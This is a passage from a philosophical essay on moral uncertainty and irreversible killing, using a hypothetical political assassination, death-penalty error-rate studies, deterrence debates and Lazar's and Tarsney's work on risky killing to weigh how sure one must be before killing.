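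Marta can reason in the same way. Suppose that after considering all her doubts, she has a credence of 0.95 that killing the officer is right. Killing him is worth 20 if she is right and −100 if she is wrong, and leaving him alone is worth 0. She could also wait while a contact in the police station makes inquiries. Waiting would reduce the value of the outcome by 2, because the contact would be taking a risk.

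| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill him now | (0.95 × 20) + (0.05 × −100) | 14 |
| Wait and learn the truth | (0.95 × 20) + (0.05 × 0) − 2 | 17 |
| Wait for an inquiry that catches half of errors | (0.95 × 20) + (0.025 × −100) − 2 | 14.5 |

Killing him now has an expected value of 14, but waiting to learn the truth is better. Learning the truth has a 5% chance of saving her from a loss of 100, so it is worth 5 before she subtracts what she loses by waiting. An inquiry that would catch only half of her possible errors is worth 2.5, which barely makes up for what she loses by waiting.

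Being able to wait also means she needs to be surer before she kills the officer. If she had to make a final choice now, killing him would be better than sparing him as long as her credence was above 100/120, or about 83%. If she can wait and learn the truth, at a loss of 2, she should kill him now only if her credence is above 98%.

Suppose instead that she could capture the officer, and that this would protect his prisoners just as well as killing him. If she learned that she had been wrong, she could release him, and the total loss from her mistake would be 5. Capturing him now would be worth (0.95 × 20) + (0.05 × −5) = 18.75, which is better than waiting to settle her doubts, even though they are the same as before.

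The −100 should already reflect the fact that he will stay dead, so subtracting something extra from the value of killing him because nobody can undo it would count the same harm twice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make a similar point about forests. They say that option value corrects an analysis that has left out waiting and learning, and is not a separate benefit to add to one that has already considered them. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

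### When waiting does not help

Waiting is worthwhile only if Marta can learn something before it is too late. Suppose the inquiry is free and will reveal the truth, but the police may transfer the officer out of her reach before it ends. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 19. This exceeds the 14 she gets by acting now only if *q* is below 5/19, or about 26%. If the inquiry instead reduces the value of waiting by 2, *q* has to be below about 16%.

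She must also be willing to act on what she learns. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of an ice cream seller who could pay for a weather forecast before deciding whether to hire a stall on the beach. If he is too lazy ever to hire the stall, the forecast is worthless to him. Likewise, if Marta's group will kill the officer whatever the contact reports, the inquiry endangers the contact for nothing.

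People may become unwilling to change course long before they do anything irreversible. Sunstein describes an American judge, Stephen Breyer, who thought courts should sometimes halt a public project until officials had studied its effects on the environment. Breyer argued that officials seldom tear down something they have nearly finished building, so a late study is unlikely to change anything. Marta's group may be similarly unwilling to reconsider once its members have bought a gun and agreed on a date.

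Waiting can also make a person's judgement worse. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he could not trust the choices he would make once he heard the Sirens. If Marta expects to be angrier next month, or to spend the month only with comrades who want the officer dead, her opinion then may be less reliable than her opinion now.

Sometimes people can learn about an act only by doing it. Fisher and Hanemann contrast environmental research, which doesn't require cutting down the forest, with oil drilling, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil. If acting is the only way to learn, that is a reason to do at least a little of it. But nobody can try out a killing on a small scale, the way a company can drill one test well. Marta may have learned something about killing from shooting the deserter that no argument could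 have taught her, but she learned it too late to help him.

Economists disagree about how widely these results apply when people can choose how much to do, such as how many trees to fell. This dispute doesn't affect killing, which is all or nothing. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, treat the result for all-or-nothing choices as established and argue that the results also apply widely to choices of amount.

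*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger 1996) reports strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information before a later choice will commit themselves less now. But someone with a strong moral conviction may not expect to learn anything. If Marta's credence were 0.99, learning the truth would seem to her to be worth only 1, so she would not give up 2 for it. But if people who feel that sure are right only 80% of the time, it would be worth far more than 2. Overconfident people therefore tend to undervalue inquiry when they most need it.

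### Can people learn what is right by waiting?

Marta's contact can find out whether the officer tortured anyone, but not whether torturers deserve to die. Waiting helps with the second question only if she can make progress on it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should value moral information in the same way as factual information. For them, moral information is anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience.

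MacAskill and colleagues give the example of the head of a charitable foundation who has $10 million to give away. She can pay for mosquito nets, which she is sure will do a great deal of good, or for a campaign to get hens out of cages. She thinks there is only a 1% chance that the hens' conditions matter morally, but if they do, the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the nets. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that she should be willing to spend 27% of her budget to find out for certain whether the hens' conditions matter.

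No moral inquiry provides certainty, and the value of the information falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If the majority opinion of philosophers is right 90% of the time, learning it is worth 18.5% of her budget. At 75% it is worth 2.9%, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because even if the philosophers sided with the hens, she would still have more reason to buy the nets.

The same thing can happen to Marta. Suppose she asks a wise friend whether it is right to kill the officer, and the friend gives the correct answer 75% of the time, whichever answer that is. If the friend says it is wrong, Marta should adjust her credence as she did when Ana disagreed with her, and it falls from 95% only to (0.95 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75), or about 86%. That is still above the 83% at which killing him is better than sparing him, so she would kill him anyway and had no reason to ask. A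 friend would have to be right more than about 79% of the time to make any difference. But if Marta's credence had started at 86%, a friend who was right only 56% of the time could have changed her decision, so even a rather unreliable moral adviser is worth consulting for someone who is not too sure of her own view.

It is hard to say how reliable moral inquiry is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look at how often they have changed their minds after studying moral questions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that people who keep changing their minds may be giving too much weight to each new argument. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this happens but think self-interest and conformity also make people slower to change their minds than they should be.

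Marta has some reason for hope, since she did change her mind about the deserter. But that took her up to ten years, and she can't wait that long to decide about the officer. Time alone also does not settle moral questions as it settles uncertainty about the weather, and people have disagreed about killing tyrants since antiquity. If she waits a month without reading, arguing or listening to anyone who disagrees with her, she will probably learn nothing about morality.

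Marta doesn't have to settle the question for everyone, though. She may never have heard some of the best arguments against political killing, which she could learn in a few days. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about a student who would be willing to study ethics for sixteen years before choosing a career, if that would tell her for certain what to do. The student may learn most of what she needs in the first few years, and the rest may not be worth the time. Similarly, Marta is likely to gain more from her first serious conversation with an opponent than from her fiftieth.

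Eventually she may have nothing useful left to learn. If she is still 95% confident after hearing the arguments and checking the evidence, waiting longer has no option value, and the calculation gives 14 for killing the officer and 0 for sparing him. Yet she is still fallible, and his death would still be irreversible. So option value can justify delaying a killing but not a permanent rule against killing. Such a rule needs another argument, for example that people who feel 95% sure about a killing are usually less reliable than they think.

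### Refusing to act can be irreversible too

Officials who face irreversible harms often appeal to the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a prominent version from the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment. Under this version, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against it.

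It is not clear what Marta should do under this principle. Under the Rio version, governments should act before they are certain. Marta could say that the officer threatens his prisoners with irreversible harm, so her uncertainty is no reason to delay stopping him. Her critics could reply that killing him would also be an irreversible harm, so they should stop her even if they are not certain that she is wrong.

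Some precautionary rules in environmental policy have the same defect as Kant's rule against risking wrongdoing. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, that governments may regulate something before anyone has proved it harmful. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejects stronger versions, which require governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. He calls these versions "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

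Limiting the precautionary principle to irreversible harms does not remove the problem, because precautions can have irreversible effects too. Sunstein proposed such a version in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), under which regulators should in effect spend money now to be able to prevent an irreversible harm later. But he later wrote that regulators usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but a country that builds expensive power stations to avoid emitting them can't get all its money back if the stations turn out to be unnecessary. Nuclear power stations may also create new irreversible dangers. He concludes that governments have to compare how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

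Marta also risks irreversible harm if she waits, because a prisoner may die under torture while she decides, and that death would be as final as the officer's. Suppose again that the inquiry has no drawback except that she may lose her chance to stop the officer, but that losing it is worth −15, instead of 0, if killing him would have been right. The chance of losing it then has to be below about 15%, rather than 26%, for waiting to be worthwhile. She may think that killing someone is worse than failing to save him, but that is a view about killing and letting die, not about irreversibility.

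Sparing the officer today leaves Marta free to kill him tomorrow, whereas killing him today leaves her no choice about him tomorrow. This is often a good reason to wait. But the prisoner's choices matter too. If she spares the officer, he will torture the prisoner tonight, which may leave the prisoner with no choices at all.

A better reply is that a harm may not happen even if one does nothing to prevent it. The officer may fall ill or lose his post, the prisoner may escape, or somebody else may rescue him. If Marta shoots the officer in the head, he will almost certainly die. This difference matters when the danger is distant or vague, as when someone proposes to kill a man for what he might do in ten years, but it matters much less when the torturer is in the next room.

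Sunstein makes the problem harder by warning that when a society keeps its options open, the burden may fall mostly on the people least able to bear it. If Marta waited, she would be less likely to become a murderer and the officer would have a chance to live, but the prisoners would suffer for it. Though they might be willing to, since they would not want anyone to kill an innocent man on their behalf, she should not treat their suffering as a small sacrifice of her own.

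Irreversibility is most useful as a guide when some options can be undone and others can't. Anthony Fisher, who wrote the 1974 paper with Arrow, said that the extra value belongs to whichever options are reversible. If Marta can capture the officer, warn his intended victims or get him transferred, she may be able to protect the prisoners without doing anything she can't take back. If she can only shoot him now or let him kill someone tonight, both options are irreversible, and she has to decide on other grounds. The case for waiting is much stronger when the person is already locked up and can't hurt anyone, because little is lost by holding him and new evidence may appear years later.

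## Does the risk of error rule out the death penalty?

Courts keep records of death penalty cases and hear appeals for years, and new evidence sometimes clears someone whom a jury sentenced to death. These cases are therefore the best evidence of how often people who were sure enough to kill were wrong.

An execution can be a mistake because the court convicted the wrong person, or because it wrongly judged that a guilty person deserved to die. Some cases fall in between, as when someone guilty only of manslaughter is executed for murder. Most of the debate, and nearly all of the evidence, is about sentencing the wrong person to death.

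### How sure a court should be

A court that had to be certain could never convict anyone, so every standard of proof accepts some wrongful convictions in order to avoid some wrongful acquittals. Suppose a wrongful acquittal does one unit of harm, a wrongful conviction does *k* units, and a juror has credence *p* that the defendant is guilty. If she convicts him, she has a 1 − *p* chance of being wrong, so the expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*). If she acquits him, the expected harm is *p*. She should therefore convict only if *p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above *k*/(*k* + 1).

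The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 0.99. American courts have never put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", but scholars usually suggest 0.9 or 0.95, according to *The Impermissibility of Execution* (Yost, 2023).

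These thresholds are for convicting someone. A court deciding whether to execute a man it has convicted of murder could make two different mistakes. It may execute an innocent man when it could have imprisoned him, or imprison a guilty man who deserved execution. The second mistake seems small beside the first, because the murderer is still locked up. If executing the innocent man is a thousand times as bad, the court should be 99.9% sure of guilt before it executes anyone. Evidence that justifies a life sentence can therefore be too weak to justify execution.

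The legal historian James Whitman doubts that the reasonable doubt rule began as a way of balancing such harms. He wrote in a summary of his book on its origins for the History News Network that the rule was originally meant to protect the souls of jurors, who feared damnation if they condemned a man wrongly. It let them convict with a clear conscience. According to *The Shadow of a Doubt* in First Things, Whitman holds that jurors' decisions became more serious when the American Revolution stopped Britain from transporting convicts to America.

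The rule probably protected defendants too. *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial* quotes a London judge who told the jury at a young man's arson trial in 1784 that a reasonable doubt "ought to decide in favor of the prisoner". But if Whitman is right, the rule can also make it easier to condemn someone, because it frees jurors from worrying about their remaining doubts. It may also not be very demanding in practice. Yost cites mock-jury research suggesting that jurors often convict when the evidence makes guilt only more likely than not.

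### How many condemned people are innocent

Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia once put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. He relied on a calculation that divided the number of known exonerations, almost all in murder and rape cases, by the number of convictions for all felonies. But about 95% of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and hardly anyone reexamines them.

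Lawyers and judges examine death sentences much more thoroughly than other sentences. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) used this scrutiny to better estimate how often courts convict innocent people. They studied all 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, the authorities had executed 943 of them and exonerated 117 (1.6% of all those sentenced).

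That 1.6% is too low an estimate of how many were innocent. Many of the prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two, while exonerations took about ten years on average. Another 2,675 had left death row for ordinary prison, usually with a life sentence. Once they no longer faced execution, people mostly stopped investigating their cases. Gross and colleagues found that courts exonerated these prisoners at about one eighth the rate of prisoners still facing execution.

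They therefore estimated how many of the 7,482 would have been exonerated if all of them had stayed under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research for studies that some patients leave early. If 100 prisoners are still under threat in some year and courts clear one of them, the chance of exoneration that year is 1%, whatever happened to prisoners who had already left. Combining these yearly chances over 21.4 years gave an estimate of 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

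This method assumes that the prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which is probably false. Officials try not to execute people who may be innocent, and often reduce their sentences instead. Gross and colleagues therefore tested the assumptions that none of the executed prisoners would ever have been cleared, and that prisoners moved to ordinary prison were twice as likely as average to be cleared. The estimate rose slightly, to 4.4%. If the moved prisoners were only as likely as average to be cleared, the same calculation would give about 3.3%.

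Some exonerated people may be guilty. If one in ten were, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.7%. But Gross and colleagues call 4.1% conservative because they think the innocent prisoners who are never exonerated outnumber the guilty ones who are. Even a rate of 3% would be more than a hundred times Scalia's figure.

The share of executed people who were innocent is probably lower than 4.1%. That rate would mean that more than 50 of the 1,320 people executed in the United States from 1977 to the end of 2012 were innocent. Gross and colleagues do not believe the number is that high, but they think it "all but certain" that several were innocent. Between 1973 and February 2014, the authorities exonerated 143 people who had been sentenced to death.

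An error rate of about 4% is possible even if juries follow the standard of proof. If jurors convicted only when they were at least 95% sure, and were right as often as they expected to be, up to 5% of the people they convicted could still be innocent. Someone who finds that intolerable when the sentence is death has to object to the standard, not just to careless juries. Many people seem to find it intolerable. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists*, which reports experiments in Japan, cites an earlier finding that opinion turns against the death penalty at an error rate between 1% and 4.1%.

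### Being wrong about what a murderer deserves

These figures exclude guilty people who did not deserve to die. Retributivists, who think punishment should give offenders what they deserve, often defend the death penalty for the worst murders. In *Ultimate Punishment*, van den Haag (1986) accepts that execution is irrevocable but thinks retribution justifies it. If he is wrong, and nobody deserves death, all 1,320 executions were wrongful. An appeal court wouldn't discover this, because it reviews whether a sentence follows the law.

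Suppose a judge is 99% sure that a man committed a murder and 90% sure that anyone who commits murder deserves to die. He should then be only about 89% sure (0.99 × 0.9) that the man deserves to die, which is below even the threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio. Weatherson and Harman would object to counting the judge's moral doubt this way. But a judge who thinks moral doubt matters at all has much more reason to worry about his 10% doubt that murderers deserve to die than about his 1% doubt that the man is guilty.

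He may also be sure that some murderers deserve death but unsure about the one in front of him. Yost mentions Andrea Yates, who drowned her five children to save them from Satan. Two juries reached opposite conclusions about whether she was sane. Yost argues that the more horrifying a murder is, the more reason there is to doubt that the killer was fully responsible for it. This seems too general, since people can do monstrous things for ordinary motives such as money. But his argument is still a problem for anyone who wants to reserve the death penalty for the worst crimes.

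### Mill's defence of hanging

On 21 April 1868, nine years after he published *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill told Parliament that England should keep hanging murderers. In his *Speech In Favor of Capital Punishment*, he argued that a quick death was less cruel than a lifetime of hard labour in a "living tomb" but frightened people more, so it could deter murder with less suffering.

Mill admitted that if a court puts an innocent person to death, "the mistake can never be corrected". He thought this objection to the death penalty unanswerable in countries whose courts were dangerous to the innocent, as he said some courts on the Continent were. But he believed English courts gave an accused murderer the benefit of the slightest doubt. He also thought juries were careful because they knew a hanging could not be undone, and might become less careful if the penalty were prison. When anything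 about a case remained "unexplained and mysterious", or more information seemed likely to turn up, he wanted the judge to recommend a lesser sentence.

Mill sensibly asked judges to keep a choice open when they could expect to learn something, but his rule protects only people whose cases look doubtful. According to Yost, more than half of the Americans whom DNA tests cleared of murder had confessed to it, and a confession usually makes a case look less doubtful. Mill also had little evidence that English courts rarely made mistakes. England had no court of criminal appeal until 1907, so many mistakes would never have come to light.

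He may have been right that the thought of an execution makes juries more careful. Gross and colleagues report that lingering doubt about guilt is the best available predictor of whether American jurors choose life imprisonment over death. But those jurors have already convicted the defendant, so even when doubt leads them to spare him, he goes to prison for life, possibly for something he didn't do.

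### Does death differ in kind from prison?

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. According to the leading opinion, death differs from life imprisonment more than a hundred-year sentence differs from one of a year or two, so courts need more reliable grounds for imposing it. On the same day, the Court upheld other states' death penalty laws, which gave juries guidance about whom to spare. The Court therefore required more care because death is final, but still allowed executions.

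In *Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1984) thought people exaggerated the difference between execution and imprisonment in how far each can be undone. He pointed out that nobody can give a man back the twenty years he spent in prison or the life he would have had outside. The state can cancel a death sentence at any time before the execution, and afterwards it can still clear the man's name and compensate his estate.

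Revoking a punishment in the strictest sense would mean putting the person back exactly where he was, which is impossible even after a month in prison. Davis therefore preferred a weaker sense, in which the state revokes a punishment if it does all it can to compensate the person, or enough that he would say it had been worth it. Yost (2011), in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*, gives an example of how the state might compensate someone it has executed. A father with an incurable disease works two jobs so that his daughter can go to college. The state executes him for a murder he did not commit, then discovers its mistake, clears his name and pays his daughter a million dollars. Since he cared most about her future, he might have chosen this if someone had offered it to him.

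Yost thinks compensation is not enough. A state that paid a wrongly convicted man a fortune but kept him locked up would not have put its mistake right. It also has to give him back control over his life, and it cannot do that once he is dead. This is a good answer to Davis, but it also raises a problem for life sentences, since many innocent prisoners die before anyone discovers the mistake.

Davis's final, more modest argument against execution was that, other things being equal, fallible people should not use a penalty that makes them less likely to correct their mistakes. The American evidence could count against life imprisonment on this argument, because courts cleared prisoners who still faced execution at about eight times the rate of those who no longer did. An innocent prisoner may have a better chance of being cleared on death row, but that is because lawyers and courts work harder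 on the case, and a state could pay for the same work on behalf of prisoners serving life. If it abolishes the death penalty without doing so, many of the innocent people it saves from execution will remain in prison.

### A duty to correct mistakes

Yost developed his own case against the death penalty in a 2019 book and restated it in 2023. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that some murderers deserve to die, and argues that it would still be wrong for the state to execute them.

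1. A state that punishes someone wrongly must put its mistake right.
2. It cannot do this for someone it has executed.
3. When a court is unsure how much punishment someone deserves, it should risk punishing him too little rather than too much. Either mistake gives him the wrong punishment, but punishing him too much also interferes with his life more than necessary.
4. Every capital case involves some uncertainty. Even if a jury has no particular reason for doubt, it can't tell whether a technician has tampered with the evidence or whether a future test will prove it wrong.
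5. Courts should therefore always choose prison over execution.

The third step seems to rule out prison sentences too. Under it, a court that is unsure whether a robber deserves ten years or eight should choose eight, but then it may be unsure between eight and six, and so on until it lets him go. Yost replies that the state doesn't have to be so cautious about prison sentences, because it can release and compensate a prisoner if it finds it has punished him too much. Mill would have had a different objection, since he thought death kinder than a life of hard labour, though he also noted that condemned prisoners gratefully accept the labour instead.

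The fourth step is harder to defend. A review of Yost's 2019 book *Against Capital Punishment* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a trial of Hitler would have involved no serious uncertainty. Yost's best reply is that even if some cases are certain, legislators probably could not write a law that picks out only those, because juries would have to apply it and mistaken juries usually feel sure. The reviewer agrees that doubt in nearly all cases is enough to justify a general ban.

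Another question in the review is whether Yost's argument would forbid the police to shoot a gunman in a shopping centre, since they may shoot the wrong person and the state could never put that right. Sudarshan, in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment and Active Voluntary Euthanasia*, raises a similar problem about doctors who end a patient's life at the patient's request, since they may be mistaken about whether the consent was valid. If people should never do anything that has a chance of being irrevocably wrong, then euthanasia is wrong too, even though several countries that have abolished the death penalty allow it.

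This principle is Kant's rule against risking wrongdoing, limited to irreversible acts, and it is still too strong. A weaker principle is enough to rule out most executions: the state should not kill someone who may be innocent when prison would serve nearly as well. The police may have no other way to stop the gunman, and a dying patient may have no other way to escape her pain, but a state that has locked up a murderer has already stopped him. Prison also punishes him severely.

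### If executions saved lives

Prison would be a much worse substitute for the death penalty if executing murderers prevented many more murders than imprisoning them does. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, start from a study that estimated that each American execution prevents about eighteen murders. They do not insist that the figure is right, and one of them is inclined to oppose the death penalty. But they argue that if the figure is even roughly right, a state that refuses to execute murderers is condemning many innocent people to death, so the state may be morally required to execute.

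On this view, fallibility and irreversibility give reasons both for and against the death penalty. Courts sometimes kill the wrong person, but murderers kill innocent people all the time, without a trial or an appeal, and those deaths are irreversible too. Sunstein and Vermeule reject the reply that the state kills the people it executes but only fails to save murder victims. They argue that this distinction may matter for individuals, but governments are responsible for protecting people, and a government that ignores domestic violence isn't excused because it only failed to act.

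Their argument would work with far fewer than eighteen murders prevented per execution. Even if 4.1% of executed people were innocent, or about one in 24, preventing one murder for every 24 executions would save about as many innocent people as the executions killed. Anyone who opposes the death penalty only because it kills innocent people would have to support it if it prevented slightly more murders than that.

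*Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* points out that the same reasoning could weaken the standard of proof. If guilty people go on to kill after juries acquit them, a wrongful acquittal is worse than it looks, so *k* is smaller and courts should convict on weaker evidence. The reasoning also seems to allow the state to frame an innocent man if his execution would deter eighteen murders. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that such a policy would terrify other innocent people and weaken deterrence, because punishment deters murder only if it falls on murderers. They are probably right, but their reply makes the wrong of framing him depend on how well the plan would work.

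Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special duties to protect people. But she argues that a government kills on purpose when it executes someone, which is different from failing to deter a private murder, and that an unjustified punishment is a distinctive kind of injustice. She also thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument would commit its supporters to other brutal punishments. They partly accept this, saying that the case for banning the torture of torturers would be much weaker if torturing one prevented eighteen acts of torture.

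Steiker's reply is strongest against executing people who do not deserve to die. If a murderer deserves death, executing him is not an unjustified punishment, and a state that executes an innocent person by mistake does not intend to kill someone innocent. But it still deliberately kills a particular man who may be innocent, when it could keep him alive and continue checking whether he is guilty. If it does this to deter murder, it should at least have good evidence that executions deter.

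There is no reliable evidence that the death penalty deters murder. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of research and concluded that it was "not informative" about whether the death penalty decreases murder, increases it or makes no difference. Among other problems, none of the studies accounted for how much prison sentences deter murder. The report recommended against using the studies to decide policy. The Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know: Deterrence and the Death Penalty* reports that murder rates have followed no consistent pattern after states abolished the death penalty, and that 88% of leading criminologists in one survey did not believe that it deters murder.

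This does not prove that executions never deter anyone. Mill asked who could know how many people the gallows had kept from becoming murderers, and that is still a good question. If a state executed 50 people a year and every 24 executions prevented one murder, there would be about two fewer murders a year, in a country that had at least 15,000 a year when Sunstein and Vermeule wrote. No study could detect an effect that small, and executions could just as easily lead to a few more murders. The state would be killing people, some of them probably innocent, without knowing whether it was saving anyone.

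## What if refusing to kill also costs lives?

A state that decides not to execute a murderer can still keep him in prison. Someone who walks in on an attempted murder can't confine the attacker, and if she holds back because she may have misread the situation, an innocent person may die, which is as irreversible as an execution. An argument for restraint that works well for executions may therefore be a bad one for someone witnessing an attack, or for a government deciding whether to stop a massacre abroad.

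McMahan (2010), in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, describes someone who sees one person trying to kill another and can stop it only by killing the attacker. She is at least 99% sure that the attacker is in the wrong, but he might be defending himself against the other person. McMahan thinks she may kill him, and it is hard to disagree. If she always held back in such cases, she would leave about 99 innocent people to die for every innocent person she avoided killing.

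As with a juror, how sure she has to be depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If she is 99% sure, she should shoot unless killing an innocent person is more than 99 times as bad as letting one die. If she is 80% sure, the limit falls to four times as bad. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would therefore shoot at 99% and hold back at 80%.

These figures assume that only killing will stop the attack. The Philosophers' Magazine's *should you stand your ground* explains that "stand your ground" laws drop the requirement that force be necessary, so a person who could avoid a threat by crossing the street may legally use force instead. Fallible people have good reason to keep that requirement, because the man they take for an attacker may be harmless, and if they cross the street, their mistake won't kill him.

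### Why not require a fixed level of confidence?

Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, concludes that requiring a standard of proof for killing in general, as courts do for criminal convictions with "beyond reasonable doubt", faces insurmountable obstacles. Such a standard might, for example, forbid killing a person without being 90% sure that he is liable to be killed, meaning that he has by his own conduct lost his right not to be killed.

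It is hard to say where the line should go, or why there should be one. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how an act could be strictly forbidden if it has a 28% chance of breaking a promise, but not wrong at all if the chance is 27%. The formula for the standard of proof in criminal trials avoids this problem by deriving the line from how bad each mistake would be, but then the line moves with the stakes. Someone should need less confidence to shoot a man who may be about to blow up a school than to shoot one who may be about to kill a single person.

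A fixed line also gives strange results when a person has to act more than once. Tarsney discusses an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in which two skiers come down a mountain by different routes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Each may be a murderer, or may not know about the avalanche. Suppose you may shoot someone only if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%. For each skier the chance is 9%, so the rule lets you shoot each skier considered alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

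Tarsney replies that each shooting is a separate choice, and that people should not apply the rule to the pair. He admits this has the odd consequence that you would be allowed to kill both skiers with a single bullet only if you could also have shot them separately.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar describes a related problem with rules that let people ignore sufficiently unlikely possibilities. Suppose a firefighter who wants to burn off some undergrowth may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. The chance that the weather will turn dangerous is higher than that, but he can divide it into many possible wind speeds, directions and temperatures until each one falls below 1%, and ignore them all. A killer could do the same by listing a hundred different ways his victim might be innocent.

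Tarsney still thinks there is a principled case for one threshold. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. If keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun, and the chance that you promised is at least 50%, then painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels. You then have no reason to choose the game, whatever your attitude to risk. This argument doesn't work if the chance is below 50%.

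A 50% threshold is far too low for killing, though. Tarsney accepts that a judge should worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and he offers the threshold only as a minimum. His argument also assumes that one option is certainly permissible, as painting a friend's house is, whereas leaving a man to his attacker might be wrong.

### How Lazar weighs rights under doubt

Lazar is a deontologist, so he thinks it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Deontologists have mostly left calculations of expected value to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Lazar argues that deontologists can use these calculations too, because the numbers can measure the strength of the moral reasons for an act, which can include people's rights.

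1. For each way the facts might be, work out how strongly the moral reasons support each option. A person's right not to be killed is a very strong reason against killing him. It applies especially to the person who would do the killing, so she may not violate it just to prevent two violations by other people.
2. Weight each figure by its probability and add up the results for each option, as when calculating expected choiceworthiness.
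3. The option with the highest total is always permissible. A person may choose another option if the better one would cost her unreasonably much, or if it is better only because it benefits her.

This avoids the puzzle about the skiers. If the reasons favour shooting one of them, they also favour shooting both, because that doubles both the expected lives saved and the expected wrong done.

The third step reflects Lazar's view that a reason can be strong enough to permit an act without being strong enough to require it. He thinks you may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two. You may also save your son from one trolley instead of saving ten strangers from another. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley onto two people. These judgements would contradict each other if there were a single scale of importance, because your son would count for more than the ten and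 the ten would count for more than the two.

On this approach, someone who is 99% sure that she is watching a murder, and who gives killing an ordinary weight, must shoot if doing so would require little sacrifice from her. The total already accounts for her doubt, so she can't use it again as an excuse. She may hold back if the attacker would probably kill her. Having to kill a man could itself be a great sacrifice, and Lazar's rule doesn't specify how much that should count.

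Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology, since every right now has a finite weight that a large enough benefit can outweigh. That is a loss for anyone who thinks some rights are absolute. But if no benefit could justify even a small risk of killing an innocent person, it would be wrong to defend a stranger from a murderer, so deontologists seem to need some weighing.

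Lazar's theory is about factual doubts, but Marta also has a moral doubt about whether a torturer is liable to be killed. Tarsney thinks the same reasoning can cover both kinds of doubt, while Harman and Weatherson would reject extending it to moral doubt.

### Why it may be worse to kill someone who is probably innocent

*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) describes Allie, a demolition worker who hears on the radio that a sniper in her building is firing into a crowd. Through a telescope she sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle, and she is 99% sure that he is the sniper. She blows up the building and kills the man, Bruce, who was holding a camera with a long lens.

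Now suppose that Allie had no telescope, that the radio hadn't said where the shots were coming from, and that she blew up the building even though she thought there was only a 20% chance that Bruce was the sniper. Many philosophers would say that she did Bruce the same wrong as before but is more to blame for it. Lazar argues that the killing itself is worse, and that in general killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the victim's innocence seemed to the killer.

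He thinks a killing shows more disrespect for the victim when the death was more likely. If Allie demolishes a building for profit despite an 80% chance that somebody is inside, she treats avoiding that person's death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit. If the chance is 1%, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit. Going ahead at 80% also makes other people less secure. She would presumably go ahead at any lower risk too, so whether people near her survive depends more on luck.

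Lazar illustrates the effect with made-up numbers. Killing an innocent person scores −100 if the killer was certain he was innocent and −50 if she was certain he was liable, with a sliding scale between. When she thinks there is a 50% chance that he is liable, killing him scores −75 if he is innocent, so the expected score is 0.5 × −75 = −37.5. With a fixed score of −100 for killing an innocent person, it would be −50. An aim worth 40 would therefore justify killing him on Lazar's view, but not if the score were fixed.

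Lazar's principle therefore makes some killings easier to justify, even though it sounds like a reason for caution, and he wants this result. Many deontologists hold that people may intentionally kill the innocent only to prevent a rare catastrophe. If so, it is hard to see how anybody could justifiably risk intentionally killing an innocent person to save one life. The problem is much bigger in war, because some of the soldiers an army has to kill will not be liable to be killed, and the army usually can't tell which ones. Lazar thinks that giving less weight to less risky killings may allow self-defence and some wars.

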